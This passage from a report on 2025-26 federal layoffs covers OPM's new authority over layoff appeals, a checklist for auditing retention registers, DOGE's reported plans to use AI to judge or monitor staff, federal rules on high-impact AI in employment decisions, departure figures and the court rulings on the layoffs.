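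The board's delays also had a political cause. Government Executive's *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* traced the backlog to periods when the board had too few members to decide cases, most recently after President Trump fired a member in February 2025. About 99% of the roughly 1,250 public comments opposed transferring the appeals to OPM. Former board member Raymond Limon objected that Congress deliberately separated personnel policy from appeals in 1978. He also said the new process would be a "paper exercise" with no chance to cross-examine witnesses. The Partnership for Public Service's *comments on Office of Personnel Management Reduction in Force Appeals proposed rule* (2026) conceded that the old process was inefficient but argued that OPM lacks the capacity and political independence to replace it. OPM's own workforce has shrunk by about 30%, according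 to FedManager.

The objection about independence is especially serious when an agency has used the WRT. OPM writes the ranking rules, supplies the tool and hears the appeals. OPM also advertises in *Reductions in Force* that it will prepare an agency's final registers and generate its notices for a fee. An employee who thinks the tool misapplied a rule would be asking OPM to find fault with its own software.

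OPM bars adjudicators from hearing an appeal if they took part in the layoff or advised on it, and an administrative law judge hears appeals from OPM's own employees. But employees of an agency that hired OPM to run its layoff aren't guaranteed one. OPM has promised to publish its final decisions on the merits, or summaries of them, which would at least let outsiders see how often employees win.

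Employees can probably still sue under the Privacy Act. Howell held that these claims belong in federal district court, and her reasoning does not depend on who hears RIF appeals. The suits cover factual errors, such as a 5 recorded as a 3, but not a supervisor's unfair judgment. They also lead to damages, not directly to reinstatement.

### What to check on a register

For a notice issued on or after September 2, 2026, an employee or auditor should:

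- Compare the ratings, veterans' status, tenure subgroup and service date with signed appraisals and official personnel forms. Auditors should also look for the same sequence of ratings repeated across an office.
- Recalculate the scores of the people just above and below the cutoff, and of anyone with missing ratings.
- Find the competitive area on the official organizational chart, and ask when the agency last changed it and whether OPM had to approve the change.
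- Look for blank or unfamiliar competitive level codes, and for people in the same job on different registers.
- Ask why anyone in the unit is missing from the register. New hires on probation may be missing legitimately.
- Ask for the written reason wherever the agency kept someone ranked below a person it released.
- Compare the number of notices with the number of positions the agency decided to cut.
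- Ask which software and version the agency used, and whether it kept the uploaded file and saved session.

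## Other software used in decisions about federal staff

### The order that created the demand

On February 11, 2025, President Trump ordered agency heads to "promptly undertake preparations to initiate large-scale reductions in force". On February 26, the day after Wired's story, the heads of OPM and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set the deadlines. Their memo, *Guidance on Agency RIF and Reorganization Plans* (Vought and Ezell, 2025), gave agencies until March 13 to submit a plan naming the competitive areas they would cut first and the number of jobs they aimed to eliminate. A second plan, covering later layoffs, was due on April 14.

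This was very fast for a RIF. Vought and Ezell's sample timeline gave an agency up to 30 days to check position descriptions and employee data, build its retention registers and draft the notices. They also suggested asking OPM for a waiver to cut the notice period from 60 days to 30. Software that builds registers quickly would clearly have been useful to an agency on that schedule, but the memo doesn't mention AutoRIF or any other layoff program.

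Vought and Ezell told agency heads to work with the DOGE team leads in their agencies on drawing competitive areas, a step that comes before any ranking. They also asked for areas that included jobs not usually considered essential during a government shutdown, with agencies' 2019 shutdown plans as the starting point. Those plans identify work that may legally continue when Congress hasn't provided money, so they are a poor guide to which jobs the government needs in normal times. Their memo exempted several groups, including the military, political appointees and positions needed for law enforcement, border security and national security.

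### The resignation offer and the five bullet points

In January 2025, OPM used its government-wide email system, for which Biasini was the named contact, to send federal employees an offer titled "A Fork in the Road". Under the offer, they could resign and stay on the payroll for several months. The system's task was much simpler than AutoRIF's, since it delivered the offer and each employee decided whether to accept it.

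On Saturday, February 22, OPM emailed employees again, asking them to reply by Monday night with about five bullet points on what they had done that week. Musk wrote on X that he would treat silence as a resignation, but OPM's email contained no such threat. *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, an NBC News story carried by NBC Bay Area, cited three sources who said the replies would go into a large language model (LLM), an AI system that analyzes and generates text, to determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". The sources said this was why OPM had asked for no links or attachments.

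Musk denied that an LLM would assess the replies, writing "No LLM needed here," Baio reported in *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses*. He described the email as a check that employees had a pulse and could answer a message. OPM told agencies that replies were voluntary, and several agencies, including the Justice Department and the FBI, told staff not to answer or to hold off. Less than half of federal workers replied to the first email, according to a White House figure in Fortune (2025). An LLM would therefore have had no reply to assess for most employees, and the lack of a reply would have been little indication of how well they worked.

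Kupor later confirmed part of NBC's report. In FedScoop's *OPM’s Scott Kupor*, a July 2025 interview, he described the use of AI on the replies as "very light" and mostly for summarizing. He said OPM had forwarded replies to agencies that wanted them. But Kupor had been in the job for only two weeks and qualified his answer with "probably", so his account is not strong evidence of what DOGE did in February. He also called the processing of the replies "very manual", according to KSL's *Trump administration formally axes Elon Musk's 'five things' email*. OPM ended the program that August.

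The accounts of NBC's three sources are reasonable evidence that someone planned to use an LLM to assess people's jobs. There is no public evidence that anyone carried out the plan, or that any employee lost a job because of an LLM's assessment.

Such a verdict would also have been hard to use in a RIF because, as Kunkler points out, an agency can't use a RIF to remove someone for individual reasons such as conduct or performance. But an LLM could help leaders choose which positions to cut, and employees would not see its influence on the retention register.

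According to *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (Ivanova, 2025), DOGE was using AI to scan employees' communications for hostility to the president. No known dismissal has been traced to this monitoring.

### GSAi and the work itself

GSAi is a chatbot for staff of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. The agency had been developing it for months before DOGE sped up its release. *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that about 150 workers tried it in February 2025 and about 1,500 had it by March. An internal memo suggested using it to draft emails, summarize text and write code, and one employee found it "about as good as an intern".

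GSAi had no reported role in selecting staff for dismissal. The memo told users not to enter personally identifiable information or nonpublic work products, which would rule out giving it personnel files. But GSA had just dismissed more than 1,000 people, and Nolan suggested that a chatbot could help justify the cuts if it made the remaining staff more productive.

Coverage of DOGE often ran together three uses of software that raise different problems for employees:

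| Use of software | Example | What an employee could check |
|---|---|---|
| Applying published ranking rules | The WRT, according to OPM | The score, by recalculating it from ratings and veterans' status |
| Judging whether a person or job is worth keeping | The plan NBC's sources described | Very little, because nobody published any criteria |
| Doing part of the work | GSAi | Whether the software really does the work that the agency says it no longer needs people for |

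An agency could combine all three by adopting a chatbot, asking an LLM which jobs the chatbot makes unnecessary, abolishing those jobs in a reorganization and then using the WRT to rank the people in them. The WRT might rank those people correctly even if the chatbot couldn't do their jobs.

### Federal rules on AI in employment decisions

Federal policy restricts some of these uses. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, agencies must take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people. The precautions include testing before use, an assessment of likely effects, continued monitoring and human oversight. Agencies must publicly disclose any waivers of these requirements, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

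OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when an agency uses it to decide on hiring, pay, promotion, performance management or termination. An agency can rebut the presumption but must explain why in writing. The main test is whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for the decision. An LLM that decided which employees were necessary would clearly meet that test. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, saw a "clear tension" between OMB's policy and the reports about DOGE, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*.

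OPM has since interpreted the test in a way that favors wider use. In OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026), Kupor advised agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, generally aren't high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and the AI's logic before adopting its output, the decision is based on the official's own review. MeriTalk reported that OPM also said human review doesn't automatically make a use lower risk.

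Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that an AI system's summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job even when a person makes the final choice. This is a serious weakness in OPM's approach, because outsiders can't easily tell whether an official examined the evidence or just approved the recommendation. The memo covers only hiring, but if OPM extended the same reasoning to layoffs, an agency could let an AI system recommend which positions to cut and skip the extra precautions as long as an official reviewed the list.

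OPM says the WRT uses no AI, so OMB's policy probably doesn't cover it. An agency may therefore have to assess the effects of an AI system that decides promotions but not those of a program that ranks thousands of people for layoff.

### Probationary employees

The government's firings of probationary employees in early 2025 did not depend on any of this software. Agencies worked from lists of people who had recently been hired or changed jobs, and did not rank them against their colleagues. A source at the CDC told Wired that managers had marked some of these employees as "mission critical", but that this made no difference.

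OPM sent agencies instructions on these firings, then revised them during litigation to say that they were not orders, according to FedScoop. Who made the decision was therefore in dispute. Employees on these lists had no score to recalculate and no retention register to inspect, so they had much less to check than employees do in a correctly run RIF.

### How many people left through RIFs

RIFs accounted for about 5% of departures from the federal workforce in 2025. In its proposed rule, OPM counted about 317,000 departures that year and classed over 92.5% of them as voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) reported Kupor's figures, according to which about 24,000 people left involuntarily, 17,000 of them through RIFs.

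The largest group, about 154,000 people by OPM's count, took deferred resignation, the program that began with the "Fork in the Road" email. Another 129,000 left through what OPM called routine attrition, and 21,000 took early retirement or buyouts. These figures and the involuntary departures add up to 328,000, so some categories probably overlap or cover slightly different periods.

OPM's newer database lists a higher figure, 352,285 departures for 2025, MeriTalk reported. Counts of new hires also differ. OPM announced 68,000, while Fortune (2026) gave 122,000 for January 2025 to January 2026. *‘Dumbsizing’* (Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh, December 2026) uses OPM data to put the net loss from January 2025 through August 2026 at about 280,000 people, or 12.1% of the workforce.

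Many former employees dispute that their departures were voluntary. In Government Executive's *OPM says 92% of fed departures this year were voluntary* (2025), a former Agriculture Department employee said that staff in one office were told they would face a RIF or relocation if they turned down the offer. Colleagues and internal messages supported this account. Employees there had a week to decide, and some received as many as 20 emails urging them to accept. A former Internal Revenue Service employee resigned after hearing that his office would soon close, but it still existed months later, with few staff.

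OPM's spokeswoman replied that the program was "fully voluntary, full stop". That was true for some people. A former refugee officer told Government Executive that she had planned to retire within a year or two anyway. But Moynihan and his coauthors point out that the original offer warned that most agencies would probably shrink, including through RIFs. An employee who resigned because of that warning still counts as a voluntary departure.

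The 17,000 figure therefore understates how much RIFs mattered. The threat of a RIF could push people out before an agency built a retention register, and no ranking rule protected the veterans or better performers who left this way. Moynihan and colleagues argue that the government may have lost some of its best staff as a result, since people with marketable skills had the most reason to leave.

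### What the courts allowed

Lawsuits over the RIFs mostly concerned whether the president could order such large cuts without Congress, not how agencies ranked people. *Reductions in Force Challenges in the Federal Courts* (Bednar, 2025) reviewed 22 district court decisions and found that judges had blocked RIFs in 14. In the other eight, judges refused to block them because they doubted that the plaintiffs could sue or that the court could hear the case, not because they had found the layoffs lawful.

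In July 2025, the Supreme Court lifted two of the most important injunctions. In *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*, it let agencies resume carrying out Trump's February order. The majority thought the government would probably succeed in showing that the order and the February 26 memo were lawful, but expressed no view on any agency's layoff plan. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result because the order told agencies to follow the law and lower courts could still examine each plan. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that the Court had overridden the trial judge's findings without studying the facts.

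The following week, in *McMahon v. New York*, the Court allowed layoffs at the Education Department to proceed and gave no reasons. Sotomayor dissented this time, arguing that the administration was trying to dismantle a department that only Congress could abolish.

Both rulings were temporary orders that did not settle whether the layoffs were legal, but they had immediate consequences. HHS completed many of its layoffs after the first ruling, and Bednar expected many of those employees not to return even if they eventually won in court.

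In autumn 2025, the administration told agencies to consider RIFs during a government shutdown. Two unions sued on September 30, and others joined later. During the 43-day shutdown, agencies sent RIF notices to thousands of employees, according to Heckman. Judge Susan Illston, who had issued the injunction that the Supreme Court lifted in July, barred agencies from issuing or enforcing RIF notices where the unions represented employees. After Congress ended the shutdown with a law that restricted layoffs, she ordered agencies to reinstate anyone they had already laid off.

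The unions and the Justice Department settled in September 2026. According to SEIU's *Unions Win Withdrawal of Shutdown Mass Firing Orders* (2026), a press release from one of the unions, the government must tell agencies that it has abandoned the policy, and agencies must remove any authorization for RIFs from their shutdown plans. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Federal agencies withdraw 2025 guidance on shutdown layoffs of federal workers* (2026), citing a federal retirees' group, reported that OMB and OPM had rescinded the guidance by early November. The settlement doesn't permanently ban layoffs during a shutdown, but an agency that wants to allow them again must give 30 days' notice before changing its plan.
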